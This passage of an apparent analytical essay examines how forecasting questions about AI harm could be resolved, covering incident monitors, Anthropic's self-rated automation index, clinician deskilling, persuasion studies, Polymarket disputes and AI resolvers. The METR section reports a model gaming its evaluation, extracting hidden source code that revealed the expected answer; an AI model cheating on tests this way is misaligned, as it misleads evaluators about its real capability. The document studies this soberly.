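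None of these cases is known to have settled a forecasting question. The remedy is to trace a claim back to people who saw the event or hold the document, and to count those sources instead of pages. This often works for a missile strike or a resignation, but less well for slow harm, where the original evidence may be one study that hundreds of articles repeat. Rewriting can also hide the harm. If half of a country's local reporters lost their jobs while AI sites doubled the number of articles about its towns, a question that measured local news by the number of articles would show an improvement.

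### Incident counts drawn from the news

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of incidents and hazards involving AI. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses news from reputable outlets, supplied by Event Registry, a service that groups articles about the same event. An AI system then picks out the incidents and sorts them by severity, type of harm, industry and other categories. The output looks like a statistical series, and a question writer could easily choose it as a resolution source.

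The monitor counts press coverage, though, which can change while the harm stays the same. If newspapers took more interest in AI, the count would include some incidents that they used to ignore. The OECD acknowledges this by describing its data as media-reported incidents. Its analysis of trends divides the reports into 14 themes and compares each theme's share of the coverage, but a theme's share can fall just because another theme gets more coverage.

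The method has also changed. The OECD's *Event Registry data* separately describes how the monitor worked before November 2024, so a question that compares 2023 with 2026 would compare figures produced by two different procedures. The monitor is even less suited to structural harm, because Event Registry looks for clusters of articles about a single event, and a gradual loss of public knowledge doesn't produce such a cluster. A resolver could mistake the loss's absence from the monitor for evidence that it wasn't occurring.

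Because the articles are public, an outsider could check the classifier for false alarms by reading the coverage of a random sample of its incidents. To find missed incidents, the outsider would also need a sample of the events the system rejected, and even that wouldn't reveal harm that no newspaper covered. The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, also uses a language model to classify its cases. The stated reason, which is sensible, is that the model can reclassify old cases under new categories. That could repair a break like the one in November 2024, provided that people check the results for both periods.

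### A developer's rating of its own automation

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an R&D Automation Index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, at less than 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. It noted that its own models made the ratings.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only direct evidence from within the companies can. But outsiders can't see the evidence they would need to check the result. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic holds the work records, defines what "leads" means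 and supplies the raters. It gains commercially if its models look capable, though a high figure could also bring unwelcome regulation.

The low figure for February is a partial check on the raters. If they consistently credited Claude with work that people led, the error would have shown up in February too, when people led nearly all the work. A constant false-alarm rate can therefore explain at most about one of the 26 points. A change in how the raters judged is harder to rule out. A newer model might judge more generously than an older one, or staff might have begun letting Claude write the records that the raters read, and those records might give Claude more of the credit.

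Outside researchers could test this by rating a random sample of tasks from both months without knowing the month or the model's rating. With 400 tasks from August, the margin of error around a figure of 26% would be about four points. That sample would be large enough to confirm a large rise, but too small to settle whether the index had passed 25%. Until someone does this, forecasters can reasonably ask what Anthropic will report, but they have no independent source for how much of the work Claude really leads.

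### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a nonprofit, tests companies' AI models from outside. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

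The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating it detected. The last column applies the three estimates to an invented question about whether the model's horizon is at least 24 hours.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | At least 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
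| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. A resolver could apply the standard method and enter No, but that would treat 11.3 hours as a finding, which METR had warned against. Any cheating METR failed to detect would also have counted as success, even under the standard method.

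METR nonetheless concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying on the longer trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review covered confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that rested on non-public information. It tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. These disclosures give a forecaster much more information than the 11.3 figure alone would.

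### What a human-checked sample would have to show

Statistical offices still have good reasons to use AI. According to Johnson, BLS lost 13% of its staff between 2024 and January 2026, and the US agency for farm statistics lost 37%. A model that sorted written job descriptions into occupation codes would leave the remaining staff more time for interviews. AI might also estimate answers for people who refuse to take part. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared a small OpenAI model's estimates with a large US survey on 84 policy questions. The model's accuracy varied, but the question and the demographic group roughly predicted it, so an office could send its interviewers where the model was likely to be inaccurate.

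Some facts still have to come from people. Johnson cites a Census Bureau official's example that no administrative record shows whether someone is looking for work. Models also do best on topics that surveys have already covered. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work by Kim and Lee, who trained a model on past rounds of a US social survey and found that it filled in missing answers well but did worse on questions nobody had asked before. Simpler methods may also match some of the models' apparent skill. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three language models with methods that use only the similarity in meaning between questions. The language models generally did better, but in one case the simpler methods matched them once 20% of the answers were known.

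A model trained on past answers is particularly likely to miss a change. Suppose that in 2032 the office that runs the invented survey interviews a fifth of its sample, and a model trained on the 2026 answers estimates the rest at the old 60%. If the interviews correctly find 48%, the published figure is 0.2 × 48% + 0.8 × 60% = 57.6%, and the question resolves No.

A random sample of people who answer for themselves can repair this. The office compares their real answers with the model's predictions for the same people and shifts the overall estimate by the difference:

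corrected share = model's average for everyone + (people's average − model's average) in the checked sample.

If the model predicts 58% for both the whole population and the checked sample, and interviews with that sample give 48%, the corrected share is 48%. The correction is right on average even when the model is poor, because the checked sample shows how large the model's error is, but a poor model makes the result less precise. With 1,000 checked people and a model that is wrong about 20% of them, the standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with 1.6 for the interviews alone. If the model is wrong about 40% of them, the standard error rises to 2.0 points, and the office would do better without the model.

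AI can make a good human survey more precise, but in this example only by about as much as 300 more interviews would. The checked sample must be random and include people who normally refuse surveys, or the correction will carry over the bias it was meant to remove. It must also come from the same period as the figure, since a model's errors in 2026 are a poor guide to its errors in 2032. Where AI sorts records instead of predicting answers, the office needs error rates for each year and each important group, including for the cases the system left out.

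Finally, the people have to be an independent check on the AI. Respondents would need to answer in front of an interviewer, without a phone. Staff who verify an AI system's categories would need to choose their own before seeing the system's, and know the subject well enough to disagree with it.

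## Human judges whose skill, independence or standards change

A panel that rules on a forecasting question in 2032 will need to be able to disagree with AI, but by then its members may have worked with it for six years. They could lose skills they no longer practise, or rely on the same assistant and repeat its mistakes. They could also depend for their income on someone who cares how they rule, or grow so used to the damage that they stop counting it as damage. Any of these could change a ruling even if every judge were sincere.

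### Doctors who worked with and without AI

Much of the evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

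Before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. When they later worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

AI may not explain all of the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. The doctors were busier, and the new patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The largest fall, 12 points, was at the centre with the highest starting rate. That rate may have been unusually high by chance, in which case part of the fall was a return to normal.

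In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who are used to AI do worse without it, and that this makes AI look more helpful in trials than it is. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), advised against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

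*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only this one study. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, whereas the Polish study counted patients with an adenoma of any size, so the rates in the table are comparable only within each row.

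| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before it, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. The less experienced doctors did no worse after AI, but their last stage came on average 17 months after their first, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues see the same weakness in another contrary result, a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unaided detection.

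The two trials also measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, a panel member who used AI every day could recover their skill by practising without it before a ruling. Neither trial tested this directly, and spotting a growth on a moving image is very different from spending a week reviewing a survey's methodology report.

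Even a moderate loss of skill could considerably weaken a panel. Suppose that each of three members has a 70% chance of noticing that false answers have entered a survey's answer key, and that their errors are independent. A majority will notice 78% of the time. If each member's chance falls by about a fifth, as the Polish detection rate did, it drops to 55%, and the majority's chance drops to 57%. The majority's chance falls further because taking a majority adds little when each member's chance is only slightly above 50%. The members would not know that anything was wrong, just as doctors don't know about the adenomas they miss.

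### Judges who consult the same assistant

A platform could respond by giving every judge a good AI assistant. Suppose five judges each get 20% of cases wrong, with independent errors, so their majority is wrong in about 6% of cases. If all five then always follow the same assistant, which is wrong in 10% of cases, each judge becomes more accurate, but the majority is now wrong in 10% of cases.

The wrong rulings would also be unanimous, whereas five independent judges would all make the same mistake in only about three in 10,000 cases. A platform that tested its judges one at a time would see only the improvement. Using different assistants would help to the extent that they made different mistakes.

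Real judges wouldn't follow an assistant every time. The best recent evidence on how far AI can move people's opinions is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to.

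The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, were paid for preparation time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

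AI's lead seems to have come from volume. It replied almost instantly, wrote 294 words per message to the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

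When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about public opinion but less so about rulings, because a panel usually decides once, and an argument that stayed persuasive for a week would be enough to sway its ruling.

The experiments don't show that AI can sway expert judges. The participants were online survey-takers giving opinions on policy, which are partly a matter of values. They had no evidence file to check or written criteria to apply, and they didn't have to defend their answers. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade, whereas a judge would normally ask an assistant for help. The results are more relevant to disputes where one side uses AI to argue its case.

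Weak evidence suggests that knowledge helps. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. But even the better-informed participants were not specialists, so we can infer little about how a statistician would respond to a long, plausible defence of a faulty survey.

### When damage starts to look normal

Judges can keep their skill and independence but apply a different standard from six years earlier. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Students who saw the same mix of colours throughout did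 not change their standard.

The shift happened even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they told people to be consistent and paid them for it. It also happened with more complicated judgments. As threatening faces became rare, people saw more of the neutral faces as threatening. As unethical research proposals became rare, people acting as an ethics board rejected more of the doubtful ones.

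With structural harm, bad cases would usually become more common rather than rarer. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people became less likely to call a given dot blue. If judges of social harm behave like this, their idea of harm will narrow as harm spreads, and they will be too slow to rule Yes. However, the researchers didn't test an increase with faces or research proposals, and their experiments involved hundreds of quick decisions, whereas a panel might make one a year.

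Other research has found the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that people who search images for a target usually miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, because they become more reluctant to call an unclear item a target. If judges followed this pattern, they would become more ready to see harm as it became more common. It is uncertain which pattern a panel would follow, because classifying articles one at a time resembles the dot task, while looking through an archive for evidence of harm is closer to searching images for a target.

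Whether people's standards shift may also depend on what they are judging. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite studies in which standards shifted when people judged women's body size but not men's. They suggest that social expectations may influence whether the shift occurs.

Something similar seems to happen with the weather. A 2019 study by Frances Moore and colleagues of more than two billion US social media posts found that people soon stopped remarking on unusual temperatures once they had experienced them repeatedly. They seemed to judge what was normal by roughly the previous two to eight years. Their posts stayed just as negative in tone, so the temperatures still bothered them. A forecast that runs from 2026 to 2032 is long enough for a similar change in what people find worth mentioning, though posting about the weather is different from ruling on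 a question.

Suppose forecasters predict whether the number of seriously misleading articles in a random sample of 100 will at least double between 2026 and 2032. In 2026, a panel of judges counts any article with three or more factual errors and finds 20, nine with exactly three errors and 11 with more. In 2032, 40 articles meet that standard, 18 with exactly three errors and 22 with more. But the panel has read so much bad journalism by then that three errors no longer seem serious, so it counts only 22 articles and rules that the number has not doubled.

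A written threshold of three errors would prevent this mistake, but someone must still decide whether a misleading omission or an exaggerated headline is an error.

### Token holders and the Ukraine minerals market

Polymarket sends its most serious disputes to a vote of UMA token holders, who may have a financial stake in the answer. Whoever proposes an outcome must post a bond, and voters with more tokens at stake have more say. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, warn that a few holders could decide the outcome if voting power is concentrated or few people vote.

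That warning applies to a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April 2025. Traders had bet about $7 million on it. The contract settled as Yes in late March, although the two governments had not announced a final agreement and did not sign one until 30 April. According to press reports, one token holder had used three accounts to cast about five million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules, but refused refunds, saying this was not a market failure.

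Some traders called this manipulation, since a large token holder could bet on Yes and then vote for it. Others blamed negligence. They said the decisive voters were regular voters with links to UMA who didn't trade on Polymarket. They thought these voters backed the outcome they expected to win, because UMA rewards people who vote with the majority and penalises those who don't.

The vote count is compatible with both accounts. To choose between them, an investigator would need to know whether the large voters, or people connected to them, also held winning bets. The answer would affect the remedy, because banning bettors from voting would prevent the alleged manipulation but would not stop voters from ignoring the evidence.

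The negligence account also shows how a sincere voter might support a wrong answer. In a simple majority vote, someone with a quarter of the votes needs just over a third of the rest to win. If other voters expect that person to win, anyone who sincerely votes for a different answer risks a penalty. A voter in that position may reasonably conclude that the others know something they don't.

A vote can be contested without being biased. Wen and colleagues describe a market worth more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and token holders ruled that this was not a suit. Traders complained that a few large holders controlled the vote, but UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected claims of manipulation. The rules didn't make clear what counted as a suit, so honest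 voters could have disagreed.

The platform can influence voters too. *Polymarket Isn't a Prediction Market for the Real World*, a May 2026 essay, describes a market on whether a suicide note by Jeffrey Epstein would become public by 8 May. A judge released a note on 6 May, and token holders' votes initially favoured Yes. Polymarket then issued a clarification that the experts in the cited articles had not directly authenticated the note. The result of a second vote was No, and several voters gave the clarification as their reason.

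The essay's author, who accuses Polymarket of deciding the result, had bet against the outcome Polymarket seemed to want. Polymarket had some basis for its reading, because the original rules required credible reports that Epstein had written the note, and The New York Times had called it "purportedly" his. Polymarket's timing is harder to defend, because people had already traded and voted. The voters who switched may have been sincere, since their instructions told them to consider Polymarket's updates.

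An AI company or campaign group that sponsors a yearly question about AI harm may reappoint the judges whose rulings it found sensible and replace the others. After a few years, the panel could lean towards the sponsor's view, even if the sponsor never discussed a case with anyone and every judge wrote exactly what they believed.

### Ways to keep judges steady

*Fixed reference cases* can reveal a change in standards. In the example of misleading articles, the platform would keep the 100 articles from 2026 and mix them, unlabelled, with those from 2032. The panel would now count 11 of the old articles as seriously misleading, instead of the original 20. If it is missing the same proportion of the misleading new articles, the corrected figure is 22 × 20/11 = 40, and the question resolves Yes. The correction works because borderline articles make up the same share of the misleading ones in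 both years. If most of the new ones were much worse, the panel would already have counted them, and the correction would exaggerate the rise.

Some experiments support controlling what judges see. Albrecht and Spektor report that Levari, in a 2022 study, reduced or removed the shift by adding more extreme examples of the category that had become rare. In the original experiment, people's standard held steady when the mix of dots stayed the same. A platform could keep its own mix the same by adding 100 harmless older articles to the 2032 sample, so that 40 of the 200 articles were misleading, the same 20% as in 2026. But to know how many to add, it would need a rough estimate of how many articles in the sample were misleading. These studies didn't test judges who re-examined social harms year after year.

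The reference cases would have to stay secret, because otherwise judges might remember them and AI assistants might have learned the accepted answers. Cases with known correct answers could also test for lost skill, provided the judges worked through them without AI. Panel members may have a good reason to change an answer, such as something they have learned since 2026, so they should explain any change.

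To address shared dependence, each judge could record a ruling and reasons before consulting an AI assistant or the other judges. In the example of five judges, a majority of the first votes would be wrong in about 6% of cases instead of 10%. Comparing first and final votes would also show how often the assistant changed judges' minds and in which direction. But this can't restore skills that judges have already lost, and it would help little if they had learned about the subject from the same AI systems. Budzyń and colleagues recommend research on techniques that make doctors think before they accept AI advice, but their study didn't test any.

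Limiting the length and pace of arguments has stronger experimental support. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, AI restricted to human speed was 4.2 points less persuasive than unrestricted AI. A platform could give each side in a dispute a word limit and give judges a few days to check the claims. This would reduce AI's advantage, but AI would remain persuasive, since the restricted version still matched the coached debaters.

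*Disclosure* of tools and interests takes little effort but probably isn't enough. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so telling judges that AI wrote a submission may not keep them from being swayed by it. Disclosing financial interests would be more useful to an investigator. If UMA voters had been required to link their voting accounts to their bets, the dispute over the minerals market might have been easier to settle. None of the studies above tested whether disclosure improves rulings. Banning judges from holding a stake in the question would go further, although they could evade the ban by trading through a friend.

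*Judges from less affected places* might notice damage that local people have come to accept, but they would know less about the country and might use the same AI assistants. If harm is rare where they live, the dot experiments suggest that they may define it more broadly and count cases that local judges would have rejected even in 2026. The experiments didn't compare judges from different places, so the size of this effect is unknown. If a local panel and an outside panel both re-judged the 2026 articles, the platform could see how far each departed from the original standard before deciding which to trust on new articles.

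## AI systems as resolvers

A panel's standards can shift over six years, but a platform could store an AI model in 2026 and run the same version in 2032. AI is also cheap enough to rule on thousands of questions, and some platforms already use it. It does well in tests on events that left a clear record, but it often fails to detect when the record is missing. That failure matters far more for questions about structural harm than for questions about sport.

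### From the criteria to a ruling

An AI resolver is usually an *agent*, a language model that can run searches and read web pages. Suppose the question is whether BLS will report an unemployment rate of at least 4.5% for October 2025. The agent reads the criteria for what counts as Yes, which source it must use and which month matters. It searches for the figure, then checks whether what it found is admissible. The Chicago Fed's estimate of 4.36% for October, for example, is inadmissible because it doesn't come from BLS. The agent then gives a ruling with reasons. If several agents disagree, the system can pass the question to another model or to a person, which is called *escalation*.

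BLS never measured unemployment for October 2025, so without a fallback clause the correct ruling is to annul the question. An AI agent that skips the admissibility check could take the 4.36% figure from a news story and rule No.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) include their agents' instructions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. The agents had to read the criteria extremely literally and keep looking for the named source instead of stopping at a search snippet. They also had to list every link and search query, and say where their ruling might be wrong.

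Literal reading keeps rulings predictable, but it can reproduce a source's mistakes. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, an essay from an investor in the industry, describes a contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end. The rules relied on the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't show the change until the 13th, so people who had bet on the correct day lost. An AI resolver that applied the rules literally would have ruled the same way.

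### 1,499 questions and five annulments

Bosse and colleagues work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools. In autumn 2025 their system wrote 1,499 questions on subjects such as court cases, hurricanes and economic data, and in January 2026 it resolved them. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro ruled on every question. They disagreed on 131, which went to a tiebreaker agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The system resolved 436 questions as Yes and 1,058 as No, and annulled five.

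An expert forecaster then checked a random 100 of these questions and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, one in each direction. In the other two, the system answered a question it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The expert thought three of the 100 questions needed annulment, and all three lacked data. The government shutdown had halted data collection for one. For the other two, the permitted sources didn't publish the required figures. The system annulled only one of the three.

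Even one in three is probably too high. The system annulled five of the 1,499 questions. If 3% needed annulment, that would be about 45 questions. At 1.1%, the bottom of the researchers' interval for the annulment rate, it would be about 16, and the system would still have caught fewer than a third of them.

The way the system handled disagreement made this worse. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled nothing, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking that the source was admissible. All five annulments came from Opus, which received only the 131 disputed questions. If all three Gemini agents failed to detect that a source was missing and agreed on an answer, the question never went to Opus.

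One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain road-safety grants on its website between two dates. Depending on its instructions, Opus either recognised that it couldn't verify this or found archived copies of the page from that period. Gemini based its ruling on the current page, which had a "last updated" date within the period.

The Gemini agents also gave the wrong answer to a question about new US sanctions on Venezuela because they found no news reports of the sanctions. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* warns that for obscure bureaucratic events, an empty search is weak evidence that nothing happened. An empty search is also weak evidence that slow social harm has not occurred.

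### Why missed annulments matter more than the average

The 95% figure is an average over questions that nearly all had answers. On the 97 checked questions with an answer, the system was right 95 times, or 98%. In the survey model, 30% of questions needed annulment under severe harm. If the system kept its 98% accuracy on the other 70% and correctly annulled one in three of the questions that needed it, its overall accuracy would fall to about 79%.

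The errors would also hide many annulments, which are the most useful warning of severe harm. In the original model, 85 of 1,000 questions end in annulment, and 60 of those are cases of severe harm. If an AI resolver wrongly entered No for two in three of these annulments, 28 would remain, and 40 of the 57 extra No rulings would be cases of severe harm. The probability of severe harm after a No ruling would rise from 13% to 18%.

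Forecasters would barely notice, because the best forecast moves only from 32% to 30%. The platform might even think its questions had improved, since fewer ended without an answer. Bosse and colleagues avoid this mistake by estimating their annulment rate, 3.9%, from the expert's rulings. They compare it with about 8% for questions on Metaculus, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 30 of 327 questions in a later tournament for AI forecasters were annulled. But the system's own annulment rate was 0.3%, the only figure a platform without an expert check would have had.

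### Three models vote on Kalshi questions

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested whether several models resolve questions better than one, using 1,189 questions from Kalshi and three fairly small or old models. Two were DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. The third was an OpenAI model, which the paper calls GPT-5 Nano in the methods and GPT-4o in the results. All three read the same search results, up to ten sources per question. Each had to answer Yes or No and state its confidence, with no option to abstain.

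| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after debate | 76.11% |

The weighted vote was right on only 12 more questions than the best single model. Kota calls this gain statistically significant, but the tests in the paper compare the voting methods with each other and with debate, not with a single model. A baseline of answering No to every question would have scored 59%.

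If three models are each right 82% of the time and make independent errors, their majority should be right about 91% of the time. These models' errors were correlated at 0.529 to 0.689, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means two models fail on exactly the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was wrong 77% of the time. The models shared search results, which probably raised these correlations, since no model could find a page the search had missed.

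For example, one question was whether the S&P 500 share index would pass 6,699.99 before 2026. All ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The three models correctly reasoned that a forecast doesn't show what the index did. But with no option to abstain, they all treated the lack of evidence as a reason to answer No, although the index had passed that level.

Separate searches would help, and different instructions might too. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, each agent searched separately. Two Gemini agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with a third, differently prompted agent on 100 to 102. More disagreement gives the system more chances to detect difficult questions, though it isn't automatically better.

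### What the debate test measured

In Kota's debate version, the models answered, read each other's reasoning and could then change their answers. Accuracy was about 76%, which Kota attributes to confident but wrong models persuading correct ones. Kota's own counts don't support this as the main cause, though the worry is reasonable, since persuasive arguments can sway people too.

The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Calculating back from the final scores gives an accuracy of only 75% to 76% before the models saw each other's answers, compared with 81% to 82% when Kota tested them separately. Something else must have lowered their accuracy, perhaps the separate prompts Kota wrote for the debate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that debate does much harm, but it also gives no reason to expect debate to catch errors the models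 share.

Kota's best result came on questions where all three models agreed and their average confidence was high. The models were right on 97.87% of these questions, which made up 47% of the total. Kota proposes sending the rest to people. Accuracy would probably be a little lower on new questions, because Kota chose the confidence cutoff using the same questions that were used to measure accuracy.

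Escalating only when there is disagreement would miss more than half of the majority vote's errors, since 114 of the 203 were unanimous. Also escalating answers outside the high-confidence group would catch all but 12 of those 114. But confidence is useful only if it falls when evidence is missing, and in the S&P 500 example a model spotted the flaw in its evidence and still kept its answer.

### Agreement with UMA's voters

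Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, matched UMA's final ruling 89.58% of the time, and the worst 71.43%. These figures may be somewhat high. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the vote, but a model that came across the published result anyway could have repeated it.

They also measure agreement with UMA's voters rather than accuracy. If the voters were wrong in 10% of these disputes, DeepSeek's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%, depending on whether it made the same mistakes as they did. A Wall Street Journal analysis of a year of votes, carried in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, gives further reason to doubt the voters' rulings. In nearly one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten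 largest accounts held more than half the votes.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether AI could pick out difficult questions in advance, so that a platform could send them to people from the start. They gave models the rules of equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets, and the best model told them apart only 57% of the time. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) reports a compatible result using a different method. Disputes seem to depend more on how events turn out than on the wording of the rules, so a platform has to decide whether to send a question to people after it has seen the evidence.

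### Settling a question from submitted evidence

Some questions may never get an answer from an outside source. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market that pays traders for evidence as well as forecasts and can settle from that evidence. In the paper's main example, traders forecast which AI model is best at some task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports every model that answers the question correctly.

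The market settles once traders have submitted a fixed number of pieces. If θᵢ is the share of the evidence that supports answer i, the market picks an answer at random with probability

P(i) = exp(θᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ/τ),

where τ controls how strongly the draw favours the best-supported answer. Suppose 60% of the evidence supports Yes and 40% supports No. With τ at 0.1, the market settles as Yes with a probability of 88%. With τ at 0.2, the probability is 73%.

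With the random draw, one more piece of evidence changes the probabilities only slightly, so a trader gains little by withholding unfavourable evidence. Hossain and colleagues prove that submitting everything and reporting honestly is always within a small margin of a trader's best strategy. But the draw also adds error. In the example with τ at 0.1, the less-supported answer still wins 12% of the time.

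The proof covers traders who withhold evidence but not those who fabricate it. By default, a language model verifies the evidence traders submit, and anyone who objects can stake money on a dispute. The market therefore still needs a reliable AI resolver, though only for the narrower task of verifying evidence.

In the invented example of a public knowledge survey, such a market could give an answer even if the survey closed before 2032, but the answer would depend on the evidence traders had. If researchers had stopped testing what adults know, traders might have little to submit beyond old results and news stories. The design can give less weight to evidence that repeats earlier submissions, but it can't supply the missing test results.

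### AI resolvers already in use

Kalshi uses an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to check employees' rulings. According to The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts* (2026), one employee enters an outcome and another rules independently. The agent then checks whether both match its own answer. Complex cases, such as a Supreme Court decision, go through another review that can include the chief regulatory officer. This arrangement is sensible if the employees rule before they see the agent's suggestion.

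The same agent reviews the wording of draft contracts. PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts* gives an example of a problem this could prevent. One contract was on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros." on an earnings call, and Kalshi settled it as No because the executive said "Warner Brothers".

Metaculus goes further in a small competition for AI forecasters, where software both writes and resolves the questions (Metaculus, 2026). Each round lasts two weeks and has about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. The competition is a good place to experiment, because a wrong ruling does little harm and the questions are short-term.

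UMA has also built an AI resolver, which Kota says can answer "Too Early" instead of Yes or No when it lacks evidence. That answer would have suited the S&P 500 question better than a forced No. Kota gives two figures for the resolver's overall accuracy, about 90% and about 78%, so it is hard to say how well it works.

### Cost, consistency and a record to inspect

The strongest argument for AI resolvers is that many questions would otherwise get no careful check. Bosse and colleagues' expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance, so 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours. According to Kota, UMA's AI resolver costs about half a cent per ruling. At that price, a platform could afford to run it every month on every open question to look for sources that had gone missing.

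AI can also be more consistent than a panel. In Wen and colleagues' test, Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs for 96% of the disputed markets, while GPT-4o did so for only 64%. A consistent model can still be wrong, but repeated runs are easy to do and help distinguish a change in the evidence from ordinary variation in the answers.

An AI ruling with a good record is easier to check than a vote by anonymous token holders, because anyone with the links and search queries can repeat the search and see whether the cited page supports the claim. An auditor will learn more from opening the sources than from reading the agent's written reasons, which deserve less trust. Kota cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

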